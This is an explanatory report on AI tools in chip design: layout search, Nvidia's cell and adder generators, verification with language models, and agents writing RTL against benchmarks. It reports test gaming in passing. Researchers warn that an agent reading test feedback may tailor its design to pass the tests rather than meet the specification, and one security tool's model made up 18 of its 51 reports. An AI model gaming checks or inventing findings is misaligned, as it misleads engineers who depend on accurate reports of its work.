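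Some large power savings also come from work outside layout. In a Synopsys example that SemiWiki describes, optimising the layout alone cut power by 5% compared with a hand-crafted version. Changing the RTL to improve the clocking saved another 13%, and using power data from a real application saved another 10%. If each percentage applies to the power left by the previous step, the total saving is about 26%, and layout contributed about a fifth of it.

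A gain on one block is even smaller as a percentage of the whole chip. If Samsung's critical blocks used 20% of a chip's power, an 8% saving on them would cut the chip's total power by 1.6%. The team could run the search on the other blocks too, but less critical blocks may have less to gain, and layout settings can't change the inside of a ready-made memory macro.

Speed gains in individual blocks add up even less. If two blocks share a clock and one can run at 3.5 gigahertz but the other only at 3.1, both run at 3.1. The team can trade the faster block's spare speed for lower power, but the chip's buyer will not see a 14% improvement in speed.

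### Why outsiders rarely compare the tools

Kahng writes that EDA licences normally forbid benchmarking, even by university users. For example, Cadence's *Academic Use Terms and Conditions Addendum for CMC* (2024) forbids any competitive analysis of Cadence's software against rival tools. Cadence can also require a university to remove or redact published material that breaks these terms or reveals confidential information. Synopsys forbids customers to disclose benchmark results for some of its hardware.

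Under these clauses, a professor would need the vendors' permission to run Cerebrus and DSO.ai on the same blocks and publish which did better. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) says such restrictions have "a chilling effect on progress" in chip design research. Some comparisons are still published, such as the San Diego group's results for Cadence's placer alongside AlphaChip's.

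Kahng calls the restrictions perfectly reasonable, and a vendor does have some reason to worry that an inexperienced user would make its tool look bad. But a customer may well have run both products on its own blocks, and the restrictions keep those results inside the company.

Companies also keep their chip designs secret. *FloorSet* (2024), a public dataset for floorplanning research, notes that intellectual-property concerns make past designs hard to share, and that the public examples are too few and too small to train modern models. Researchers therefore test on open-source processors or artificial circuits, which may behave differently from a commercial chip.

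### Predicting problems early

Predictive models can estimate delay, congestion or rule violations before the router runs, giving a program the warning it needs to stop a bad run early. Verma lists congestion maps, critical timing paths and placement coordinates among the data that DSO.ai collects from its runs.

Vendors publish little about how accurate their predictors are, but Nvidia has described in detail the predictor used by NVCell, a program that arranges and wires the transistors inside standard cells. Some arrangements leave no legal way to draw the wires, and running the router to find this out is slow.

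Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (*NVCell*, 2021) took 90% of the cells in a library, generated 20 arrangements of each, and ran the router on all of them. They then trained a neural network to classify arrangements as routable, routable with rule violations, or unroutable. The network was right more than 92% of the time on cells not used in training.

The predictor, a neural network, let NVCell finish an additional 9.5% of the cells. It is too slow to use throughout the search, so NVCell starts with a simple count of crossing wires and switches to the predictor near the end.

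Predictors are least reliable on a new manufacturing process, where engineers most need them. *EDALearn* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) offers a benchmark that covers the design flow from RTL to sign-off, to make predictors easier to train and compare.

### Nvidia's standard cells

Each new manufacturing process needs a new library of standard cells. All cells in a library have the same height, so making a cell narrower reduces its area, and a small saving repeats wherever the cell appears.

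NVCell, which is known for using RL, relies on older methods for much of the layout process. Simulated annealing arranges the transistors, and a genetic algorithm generates possible wiring by combining and randomly altering good candidates. An RL agent then fixes rule violations in the lowest metal layer by adding pieces of metal one at a time. The agent receives a small penalty for each piece and a large reward when the number of violations falls.

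Ren and colleagues trained this agent on a single flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, and it worked on every other cell they tried. They explain that violations are local patterns that look much the same in any cell. AlphaChip's task is harder in this respect because a good place for a macro depends on the whole block.

They also trained an RL agent to replace annealing. The agent matched annealing's cell width on 84% of test cells, and its cells were 1.3% wider on average. But it took seconds, whereas annealing could take more than an hour on complicated cells. In macro placement, RL was slower than annealing, so neither case supports a general conclusion about the two methods.

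Ren and colleagues compared the full NVCell system with an existing industrial library of more than 1,000 cells. NVCell produced legal layouts for over 92% of them. Of those, 15% were narrower than the library's version, fewer than 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. They caution that the library's designers had not aimed for minimum width in every cell.

Later versions mostly improved the success rate. Ho, Chandna and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation*, compared three versions on 1,078 cells in a 5-nanometre process. The original completed 91.2% of them, the second 98.8% and the newest 100%. The newest uses a neural network to group transistors that should sit together. Of its cells, 14.5% were narrower than the library's, 83.3% were the same width and 2.2% were wider. It also completed all 938 cells in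 a 3-nanometre test without retraining, though 4.4% of those were wider.

A complete set of legal cells can still include poor ones. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), also from Nvidia, reports that automated layout still struggles to produce competitive versions of complex cells that store data, and uses a language model to suggest better groupings.

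Layout methods that don't use machine learning are also improving. *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) generates cells by constraint programming, which states the design rules as mathematical conditions and searches for a layout that satisfies them. Comparing this method with NVCell on the same cells would be more informative than another comparison with human designers.

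At Nvidia's 2026 GTC conference, chief scientist Bill Dally said that moving a library of 2,500–3,000 cells to a new process used to take eight people about 10 months (quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*). He said NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor, with results as good as or better than the human designs in size, power and delay. In Nvidia's earlier blog post *Silicon Express Lanes*, Dally said engineers still designed a few difficult cells by hand.

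The published cell widths support Dally's claim about quality, at least for size. Only Nvidia can check the claim about time, and the comparison leaves out the years its researchers spent building NVCell. Even if that claim is right, 80 person-months is a small part of a large project. Kahng says design teams for leading chips routinely have thousands of engineers, and a team of 1,000 does 80 person-months of work every two or three days. If other engineers need the library before they can start, the shorter wait may matter more than the saved labour. Dally said that Nvidia is still "a long way" from AI designing chips without human input, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

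### Nvidia's adders

An adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers. As in addition on paper, one column can carry a 1 into the next. The smallest adders pass the carry along one column at a time, so the last column can't be finished until all the others are. Faster ones compute the carries for groups of columns in parallel, which takes more gates. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied where to put those extra gates.

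Nvidia's PrefixRL designs adders by starting from one of two textbook adders and adding or removing one carry-computing element at a time. A 32-bit adder has 465 places where such an element is optional. After each change, the program repairs the design so that it still adds correctly, and a synthesis tool turns it into gates and optimises them. The reward is the reduction in area and delay.

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) compared adders designed by reinforcement learning (RL) to adders from textbooks and earlier research. At equal delay, the 64-bit RL adders were up to 30.2% smaller. The 32-bit ones were up to 16% smaller at the tightest timing, but only 2–8% smaller over much of the range. The paper also compared seven RL adders in an 8-nanometre process to those a leading commercial tool supplies. The RL adders were smaller and faster at every timing target except the most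 demanding.

In a later comparison, Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than the commercial tool's at the same delay. Dally said at GTC that the program's "totally bizarre designs" are 20 or 30% better than human ones. That fits the best 64-bit results but overstates the gain for most 32-bit adders, and the 25% figure comes from a comparison with another program's adder, not a human's.

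Roy and colleagues also ran into a version of the proxy-cost problem. When they trained the program on a simple formula for area and delay, its adders were up to 11.7% smaller than published adders from simulated annealing. But once a synthesis tool had optimised the circuits, both sets of adders did worse than some older designs. Putting the synthesis tool inside the training loop solved the problem, but training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

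They argue that annealing could not use such slow feedback because it makes changes one at a time. That is doubtful, since the San Diego group's annealing program for macros runs 80 searches in parallel. RL may not be the best learning method for adders. Nvidia has since reported that a generative model finds better adders with a fraction of the computing.

Nvidia says its Hopper graphics processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. This is good evidence that the circuits work in real products, but they are tiny. The one Nvidia illustrates covers 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 were that size and each was 25% smaller than the alternative, they would save about 0.14 square millimetres in total, or less than 0.02% of an 800-square-millimetre chip. The circuits may also save power or remove a timing bottleneck, which could matter more than the area saved, but Nvidia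 has not published a figure for the overall benefit to the chip.

### Analogue layout

Everything so far concerns digital circuits, where a signal only has to be read as 0 or 1. Most chips also contain analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, for example in radios, sensors and power supplies. Engineers still lay out much of this circuitry by hand.

One reason is that small physical differences change how an analogue circuit behaves. Many amplifiers compare two inputs using a pair of transistors that should behave identically. If one has a longer wire or sits closer to a hot part of the chip, the amplifier will register a difference between the inputs that isn't there. In a digital block, a slightly longer wire usually just uses up some of the spare time allowed for a signal to arrive. Analogue engineers therefore arrange sensitive parts symmetrically, but they often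 know from experience which symmetries matter and haven't written them down as rules a program could follow.

Analogue layouts are also harder to score. A digital placer can improve a layout considerably by shortening wires, but an amplifier has to meet targets for gain, noise, speed and power together, and improving one often harms another. Checking these targets takes detailed simulation. Machine learning tools also have less reuse to learn from, because analogue designers cannot assemble a circuit from a catalogue of standard cells in the same way.

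Research systems have begun to do parts of the job. Tom's Hardware mentions one, AnalogGenie, which proposes new ways to connect components before layout begins. Borivoje Nikolić, an engineering professor at Berkeley, says AI may have an advantage when a design moves to a new manufacturing process, because people tend to assume that the old circuit is still close to the best one, while a program doesn't have to.

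However, the tests still don't fully reflect production requirements. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), which sets circuit-design tasks for agents, passes a circuit if it meets the listed electrical specifications, but warns that such a circuit can have component values or an area that would be impractical to manufacture.

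## How is AI used to check that a chip design is correct?

Machine-learning models choose which tests to run on a design. Language models write tests, trace failures to their causes, and write rules that proof tools then check the design against. In nearly all of these uses, a conventional simulator or proof tool checks the model's output. But these tools can only compare a design with a description of what it should do, so they miss any mistake that the design and its tests share. The published studies mostly cover single blocks, which are far smaller than a production chip.

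### Why tests can't cover everything

A block with 100 one-bit registers has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A simulator that visited a billion states a second would need 40 trillion years to visit them all. Many of those states can never occur, but a bug may also depend on the order in which the block passes through several of the states that can. A block with 100 registers is also very small, since a 64-entry queue with 100 bits per request stores 6,400 bits.

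Teams therefore work towards coverage targets. The simulator checks off behaviours on the engineers' list and automatically counts the share of RTL lines that ran (line coverage) and the share of if/else outcomes that occurred (branch coverage). Coverage shows only that a test reached a situation, so a test that fills the queue without checking the output still counts towards it. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues write in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) that no single metric can establish that verification is complete.

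Proof tools represent the design as a large logical formula and check whether any state could break a given rule, without visiting the states one by one. The formula can become too hard to solve as the block grows.

### Choosing which tests to run

After each change to the RTL, the team reruns its collection of tests, called a regression. Randomly generated tests often repeat one another, so a model can save time by picking out the useful ones. It takes a description of each test, such as its settings or sequence of instructions, and selects or ranks the tests.

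*Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) describes two ways to use AI to choose tests for a chip design. One picks tests that look unlike those already run, which requires no coverage data. The other learns from earlier runs which tests reach which coverage points, but the team must first simulate some redundant tests to train it. Researchers have combined the two methods on a commercial radar signal processor.

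The simulator then measures how much the selected tests cover. In *Optimizing Coverage-Driven Verification Using Machine Learning and PyUVM* (2025), the tests selected for an arithmetic unit reached 99% coverage in 20 runs, compared with 500 for the original regression. Simulation time fell less sharply, from 426 seconds to 175. The method matters more on large designs, where a single simulation can take hours.

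Skipping a test is risky because two tests can reach the same coverage points even if only one exposes a bug. A careful team could run only the selected tests each day and still run the full regression before it freezes the RTL.

### Tracing failures to their cause

A single bug can make hundreds of tests fail, so engineers first sort the failures by likely cause. An AI model can help by grouping failures that have similar error logs or similar waveforms, which record each signal's value over time. *VCDiag* (2025) classifies waveforms for this purpose. An engineer can then investigate one failure from each group, fix the bug and rerun the rest. If the model has grouped failures from two different bugs, some of the tests will still fail.

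Language models can also suggest why a check failed and how to fix the design. *FVDebug* (2025) starts from a failed proof and the counterexample that the proof tool supplies, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. The system traces the failure backwards from signal to signal, and a language model ranks possible explanations and writes a correction. On 38 failures, the first correction worked 71.1% of the time, and at least one of five worked 86.8% of the time. The system's explanations scored 95.6% for quality, but Zheng and colleagues note that a language model gave that score. The repair rates are better evidence because a tool can check a repair, though a repair that passes may still break something that no test covers.

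Waveforms are hard for language models to use because the text file for a large block can exceed 10 gigabytes. In *Back to the Future*, Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) convert the waveform into a database that their agents search by writing queries. The agents answered 143 of 150 questions correctly on designs with 18,450 signals.

Most of those questions were simple lookups, such as the value of a signal at a given time. The agents were 87.5% accurate when they had to find the RTL file behind a signal. Explaining a real failure takes several such steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

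### Writing testbenches and tests

A testbench is the simulated environment that sends inputs to a block and checks its outputs. A language model can write the testbench from the specification, usually with access to the RTL code. The simulator shows whether the testbench runs and how much of the design it covers, but not whether the expected outputs are right.

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to reduce that risk. The system also takes a register map, a file that lists each control register's address, starting value and access rules. Conventional software turns the map into a model of the registers, which supplies the expected values. The language model only plans which features to test, usually 10 to 20 per block, and writes a test for each.

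The system runs every test and lets the model try once to fix a test that crashes. It then shows the model which parts of the RTL the tests have not covered and prompts it for another test, for up to five rounds. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, this took about 150 seconds and cost $0.11 per block.

The researchers tested nine blocks. Five came from a contest and had 323 to 795 lines of RTL. The other four came from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and gave these results with Claude:

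| OpenTitan block | Lines of RTL | Tests that passed | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 7,013 | 91% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Serial port | 9,731 | 100% | 76.3% | 90.9% |
| Message authentication | 14,922 | 55% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| Encryption | 27,591 | 55% | 68.6% | 53.3% |

Across all nine blocks, 80.9% of the tests passed, and they covered 74.5% of lines and 88.4% of branches on average. When Claude had to write everything in one attempt, without the system's tool feedback and templates, it did not produce a usable testbench for any block.

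AgentDV's tests mostly read and write registers individually, which limits how well they can test encryption blocks. To encrypt something, a test has to load a key, load the data, start the engine, wait, and read the result. On the contest's small encryption block, AgentDV's tests covered 93% of the branches but only 37% of the lines, because most of the encryption logic never ran.

Goli and colleagues ran the tests on clean RTL, so a failed test usually meant that the test was wrong. The 80.9% pass rate therefore means that about one test in five raised a false alarm. They did not measure how many real bugs the tests would catch, which is what a verification team most needs to know.

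### Writing rules for proof tools

An assertion is a rule that the design must always obey, such as "if the queue is full and nothing leaves, the write position does not move". A language model writes the rule in SystemVerilog from a sentence in the specification, sometimes using the RTL as well. A proof tool then proves the rule, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

A proven assertion can still be useless. For example, "If the queue is both full and empty, it accepts no requests" holds for any working queue because the condition never arises. An assertion can also be wrong but pass if the model copied its rule from faulty RTL. According to Zheng and colleagues, access to the RTL helps a model get signal names and timing right, but it makes the assertions less independent of the design they are supposed to check.

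*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can detect such useless assertions. It contains 83 open-source designs, including processors, memory controllers and encryption blocks, with an average of 2,888 lines of RTL. In four of the five earlier benchmarks the paper lists, the averages ranged from 18 to 167 lines. Each design comes with 20 versions that have one planted bug each and one version that has five.

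In one task, the model gets only the specification and writes assertions to guard against future mistakes. In the other, it also gets the version with five bugs and must write assertions that expose them. The benchmark checks whether the assertions compile, whether they hold on the correct design, how much of the logic they involve, and how many planted bugs they catch. An assertion about an impossible condition would pass the first two checks but would not catch any bugs.

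*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), a broader benchmark, found misplaced assertions and insufficient coverage among the typical failures of language models in verification.

### Helping a proof tool finish

Proof tools often work by induction, showing that a rule holds when the chip starts and that no single clock cycle can break it. The second step can fail because of states the chip never reaches. Suppose a queue stores a count of its requests as well as its read and write positions. The tool may check a state in which the count is 3 but the positions imply 64 requests. The queue could overflow from that state, so the proof fails even though the design is correct.

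An engineer would fix this by adding a helper rule, called an invariant, which states that the count always matches the positions. A language model can read the RTL and suggest invariants, but the tool has to prove each one before relying on it, so a bad suggestion wastes computing time but can't produce a false proof. Zheng and colleagues describe one such system, CIII, which returns failed attempts to the model for correction. Its developers used it to verify several processor designs.

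A model can also improve the search for a proof. IC3-Evolve, another system in the survey, uses a language model to rewrite a proof tool's search rules. It keeps a change only if the resulting proofs pass an independent check and the counterexamples can be replayed. The finished tool runs without the language model. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), a neural network forms part of the proof itself. On 194 hardware problems, the method compared favourably with leading academic and commercial tools.

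Language models can also manage the whole process, from reading the specification to analysing counterexamples, but people still do much of the work. Zheng and colleagues put the end-to-end automation rate of one such system, Saarthi, at about 40%.

### How far the tests are from a production chip

The largest design in the AgentDV study, at 27,591 lines of code, is one block of a security chip. A flagship processor combines many blocks and has billions of transistors. Lines of code don't convert directly to transistors, since one line can describe a memory of almost any size, but the processor is clearly far larger.

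Two blocks of a chip can each meet their own specification and still fail when connected, for example if each waits for the other to send first. Testing each block alone can't find such a bug. Zheng and colleagues describe a newer system, UVMarvel, that tests several connected blocks, but it depends on a library of communication rules that engineers built by hand.

Many bugs also take a long time to appear. The waveforms in Yang and colleagues' study cover at most 800 nanoseconds, or 800 cycles of a 1-gigahertz clock. At that speed, a processor running software goes through a billion cycles every second.

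Tests on public designs may also overstate how well language models would do on a company's own chip, because those designs may have been in the models' training data. However, some of these studies used models that are now old. In Wu, Gokmen and colleagues' *BEHAVE* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a correct reference model, a program that computes the expected outputs, for 90% of 60 tasks. This is a strong result, but it again comes from separate tasks rather than a whole chip.

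### When the design and the test share a mistake

Suppose a specification requires a full 64-entry queue to accept a new request if another request leaves in the same clock cycle, but a language model writes RTL that refuses every new request while the queue is full.

The same model then writes the test. The test fills the queue, removes one request and sends another in the same cycle, and checks that the queue refuses the new request. The RTL does refuse it, so the test passes and the coverage report marks the case as exercised. But the designer of the processor core followed the specification correctly, so the core treats the refused request as accepted and never sends it again, and the request is lost.

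More tests from the same model would probably contain the same mistake. If the RTL had been correct, an agent that revised it until the tests passed would have introduced the bug.

*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analysed 306 faulty designs and concluded that larger models and more training on RTL can reduce plain coding errors, but that misunderstanding the specification remains the main obstacle.

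The BEHAVE results give a rough idea of how much a shared cause of errors could matter. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote both a design and a reference model for each task, and the researchers checked each against a hidden correct version. The design was wrong in 9 of the 60 tasks and the reference model in 6. Both would be wrong in about one task if these errors were unrelated, but the overlap could be as many as six if they came from the same misreadings.

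### What can catch a shared mistake

Chip companies already guard against this problem by having different people write the design and the tests. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 industry survey in which projects averaged about 14 verification engineers and 12 designers at their peak. A team that uses language models can keep this separation by taking the expected behaviour from another source, as AgentDV does with its register map. However, the map can't be used to check whether an encryption block encrypts correctly.

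Checking a design against its specification doesn't help much if the specification is unclear. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that its output is valid. The specification allowed the signal to rise either with the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the official test accepted only the later timing. The paper's AI system audits its work against the specification, so it could not detect the problem. The paper attributes three other failures to contradictions between specifications and official tests, so tests written by people need checking too.

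Formal equivalence checking is a stricter comparison, in which a tool proves that two designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. It is most useful when the team has a trusted design to compare with, which it usually lacks for a new block. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between language models instead. Four models from different developers each wrote five versions of a design, and a proof tool grouped the versions that behaved identically. The researchers accepted the largest group if it included work from all four models.

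The researchers tested this on 70 small design tasks. All four models agreed on 19, and 18 of those designs were correct. When no agreement was required, the largest group was correct in 44 of the 70. When the researchers instead grouped designs by simulating them with tests written by a language model, between 43% and 84% of the accepted designs were correct, depending on which model wrote the tests. Weak tests failed to separate correct designs from incorrect ones.

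Proven agreement is therefore much more reliable than passing generated tests, but it left 51 of the 70 tasks undecided. One of the 19 accepted designs was wrong, and models from all four developers had made the same mistake. With so few accepted designs, the researchers' 95% interval for the share that are correct is wide, from 75% to 99%.

Asking another model whether a design looks right worked worse. In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 29% of the faulty designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved only 3% of the faulty designs, but also only 14% of the correct ones.

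Engineers can check a test by deliberately planting a bug in the RTL and seeing whether the test fails. This exposes tests that never check the output and assertions about impossible conditions. It works less well when the design and the test share a mistake. If someone planted a change that made the faulty queue accept the request, the test would fail and the engineers would count a bug caught, although the change had repaired the design. The method also depends on planting realistic bugs, and Zheng and colleagues warn that artificial ones can be too easy to detect.

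A human reviewer who knows what the queue is for might quickly spot the problem in a plain sentence such as "a full queue refuses every request", but could easily miss it in several hundred lines of test code. It therefore makes sense for the model to list the behaviours it intends to test, and for an engineer to approve the list before the model writes any code. However, a large chip has far more behaviours than anyone can review carefully, and false alarms take up reviewers' time. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, MARVEL, a system that looks for security flaws, produced 51 reports on a chip design based on OpenTitan. Of those, 19 described real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings, and the model had made up the other 18.

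## Can language-model agents design a chip from a specification?

Language-model agents can design small chips from a specification. Agents have turned a written specification of a simple processor into a finished layout without human help, but their developers have not reported manufacturing the processor. The best agent of 2026 solves nearly all benchmark problems when it can see why it failed and try again. Agents that never see the final test's results solve about half of the harder problems. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell agents for parts of this work, and engineers still approve the results.

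### How the agent loop works

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the 64-entry queue. The agent reads the specification and writes the RTL, including these lines of Verilog, which keep count of the stored requests:

```verilog
reg  [5:0] count;              // requests now in the queue
wire full = (count == 64);

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)                       count <= 0;
  else if (push && !pop && !full)  count <= count + 1;
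  else if (pop && !push)           count <= count - 1;
```

Here `push` means a request arrives and `pop` means one leaves. The code compiles because it is legal Verilog, but `count` has only six bits and can't hold a number above 63. When the 64th request arrives, `count` rolls over from 63 to 0, so the queue looks empty and the next request overwrites an old one.

A checking program might warn that the comparison with 64 can never be true. If it doesn't, simulation will expose the fault if some test fills the queue. That test sends 64 requests, checks that `full` is 1, and reports that it is 0. The agent reads the message, sees in the waveform that `count` goes from 63 to 0, widens the register from six bits to seven, and reruns all the tests.

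Once the tests pass, the agent runs synthesis and reads the timing report. If the signal `full` arrives too late, the agent might calculate it one cycle earlier and store it in a register. That changes the RTL, so the agent has to simulate the design again. It repeats these steps until the design meets its PPA targets or the budget runs out.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how their agent found a bug in a processor it was building for RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. The agent compared every result with Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V processor. In one test, the new processor wrote to register 5 when Spike wrote to register 2. The agent turned the waveform into a table, wrote a short Python script to find the mismatch, and traced it to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to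 cancel it.

### From exercises to engineers' problems

Early benchmarks used small exercises. VerilogEval has 156 problems from HDLBits, a website for people learning Verilog, and RTLLM has 50 somewhat larger designs. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* reports that by mid-2025 general-purpose models had solved up to 63% of such problems with one attempt at each, and agents had solved up to 94%.

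These scores are weak evidence of how well agents would handle commercial design. *Veri-Sure* (2026) sorted all 156 VerilogEval problems by type and found too few of the modules that dominate real RTL work, such as protocol controllers and buffers. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, also criticizes relying on such tests, because they are much simpler than real design work.

Nvidia released *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP) in June 2025 as a harder test. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and Nvidia kept 783 after checking them. Some ask for new RTL, while others ask the model to modify a module, fix a bug or write part of a testbench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved 34% of the single-turn code-generation problems, but only 6% of those that asked for a testbench's checking logic.

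The highest score since then comes from Nvidia itself. In June 2026, Yu, Deng and colleagues reported in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* that an agent called HORIZON, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3, had solved every problem in nine CVDP categories. It also scored 100% on the VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench benchmarks, although the researchers did not count one ChipBench failure because the test contradicted the specification.

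After HORIZON's first round of work, 23.9% of the CVDP problems passed. It needed 82 rounds to pass the last of the code-completion problems. In total, it used 210 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), nearly all of them on CVDP.

Other agents score much lower. *CktFormalizer* (2026) gave an agent using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol up to 100 turns per problem, with the compiler's messages as feedback. The agent passed 94.2% of VerilogEval and 74% of RTLLM, but only 50% of 168 CVDP problems. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), two general-purpose coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each solved 12 of 24 CVDP tasks that involve several files. Across these two agents and a third, 13 of 18 attempts to write RTL from a specification succeeded, but only 7 of 18 attempts to refine existing RTL did.

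These CVDP scores are not directly comparable because each project chose its own subset of problems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), for example, used 302 of the 783. It left out 187 because they need a commercial simulator and 166 because they need an agent that can work with several files. The omitted problems include much of the testbench writing that models struggled with most in 2025.

### What a pass means

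A design passes if it produces the expected outputs in the benchmark's simulation. CVDP's designers meant to keep the test program hidden from the model. HORIZON, however, could resubmit its work 82 times and read the simulator's messages and failure traces after every round.

The feedback is realistic, since engineers also debug from failure messages, but the same test then determines the final score. Yu and colleagues warn that the agent may fit its RTL to the tests instead of the specification, and that existing RTL benchmarks generally cannot detect this. They recommend keeping a second set of tests hidden until the end, as some software benchmarks do. HORIZON's 100% shows that an agent can revise its design until it passes a known test. The 50% scores are probably a better guide to how often an agent gets an unfamiliar block right before anyone else checks it.

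The tests can also miss errors. *GateTruth* (2026) planted faults in RTLLM's reference designs and found that the public testbenches caught only about 56% of them. Youngman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of the designs that passed their testbenches failed a formal equivalence check. Even correct designs can be larger than necessary. In another study they cite, designs written by language models took up 11–38% more area than versions optimised by people.

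Unlike most papers, *CktFormalizer* also simulated the netlists that synthesis produced. Of the 84 CVDP designs that passed as RTL, only about 25 (15% of the original 168 problems) passed again as netlists. The tests may have caused some of these failures, for example because they try a module in several configurations, while a netlist normally has only one. But a netlist is closer than RTL to what a factory would make, so a team could not ignore such a result.

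Models may also have been trained on the problems. This is very likely for VerilogEval, whose exercises come from a public website. Nvidia's engineers wrote the CVDP problems from scratch, and *GateTruth* notes that the public release contains no usable reference designs. Models trained since June 2025 may have had the CVDP questions in their training data, but are less likely to have had the official answers.

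The newest version of CVDP is more realistic but less protected against memorized answers. Si2 (2026), an industry body that is adopting the benchmark, says the June 2026 release adds 100 problems from more than 40 open-source repositories, with larger designs and bugs inserted by hand. A model that has memorized the original repository could restore the correct code without working out what was wrong.

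Design size is another limit. Youngman and colleagues report that systems have failed completely on designs longer than about 3,500 lines. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from having agents first write down which modules a design needs, how they connect, and what each must do. Other agents then write and test the modules one at a time before joining them. The system completed all seven of the larger designs it was tested on, including a RISC-V processor, while one earlier system completed only one of them and another completed none. However, the researchers chose the seven designs and wrote the tests themselves, and the designs average only 780 lines.

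### Should agents write RTL at all?

In high-level synthesis, a designer describes a computation in C++ and a compiler decides what happens in each clock cycle and writes the RTL. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) had agents solve nine tasks in both RTL and C++. The tasks came from areas such as robotics and language-model inference, and the target was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture.

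The C++ designs ran 2.31 times as fast on average, and 2.6 times as fast after the agents edited the RTL that the compiler had produced. In one case, the compiler's RTL used two multipliers and kept the larger product, although the sign of one input already determined which product would be larger. The agent changed the circuit to choose the input before multiplying, so it needed only one multiplier.

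The benefit depended heavily on the model. From the published results, the speed-up from C++ works out to about 3.6 times for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 1.7 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini also failed to produce a valid RTL design for three tasks but succeeded on all three in C++. The compiler seems to supply hardware knowledge that the weaker model lacks, so the advantage of C++ may shrink as models improve. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the results for individual tasks are unreliable.

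The extra speed can require much more logic. In one task, the circuit had to remove overlapping boxes from an object detector's output. In C++, Gemini needed two short instructions to make the circuit process 256 boxes at once, and the compiler turned the program into 43,914 lines of Verilog. The RTL Gemini wrote directly was 378 lines long and handled at most 32 boxes at once. The C++ version needed about 15 times fewer clock cycles but used about 22 times as much logic. Any design that used less than 60% of the large FPGA was valid, but a company making its own chip has to pay for the area. GPT-5.6 Sol's RTL for the same task was faster than its C++ version.

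Another option is to give agents a hardware language designed for them. *Arch* (2026) presents such a language and reports that solutions written in it passed all 94 of CVDP's code-completion tasks, the category in which HORIZON needed 82 rounds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in 65 of these tasks the prompt supplied a partial design or interface, and the Arch solutions could start from scratch. The paper also excluded 15 tasks from its wider test, such as those that asked for a bug fix in existing RTL. A company that reuses most of its RTL would need agents that can do such work.

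### Whole processors

The company Verkor is developing Design Conductor, whose first version designed a processor called VerCore in December 2025. *Design Conductor 2.0*, by Verkor employees Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), reports that the second version produced VerTQ, a chip design that speeds up language models. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had agents design a small system-on-chip with a processor, memory and connections to other devices. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended an existing processor.

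| Design | What the agents received | Human help during the work | Process | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219-word specification, manuals, Spike | None, until people stopped the run after 12 hours | ASAP7 (academic 7-nanometre model) | Layout, 1.48 GHz |
| VerTQ | About a page of instructions, research papers, working software | None in 80 hours, according to Verkor | FPGA | FPGA layout, 125 MHz |
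| ChipOmni's system-on-chip | Specification in ordinary language, in three stages | None after the start | Not named | Layout that passed sign-off, 25 MHz |
| Extended RISC-V processor | A simple working processor | A person set goals, suggested directions and approved work | FPGA | Ran on a circuit board |

VerCore scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a small standard test program. Krishna and colleagues compare that to an Intel Celeron SU2300, a low-end laptop processor that they date to 2011. The clock speed is an estimate from design tools. No factory uses the ASAP7 process, so nobody could manufacture this layout as it stands. The area figure excludes the caches. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the specification doesn't require interrupts or memory management, which Linux normally relies on.

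People also contributed more than the 219 words suggest. Spike gave the agent the correct result of every instruction, and a team designing a new kind of chip would have to build its own reference. Krishna and colleagues say the specification had to be extremely precise and measurable. When they left out a limit on the average number of cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

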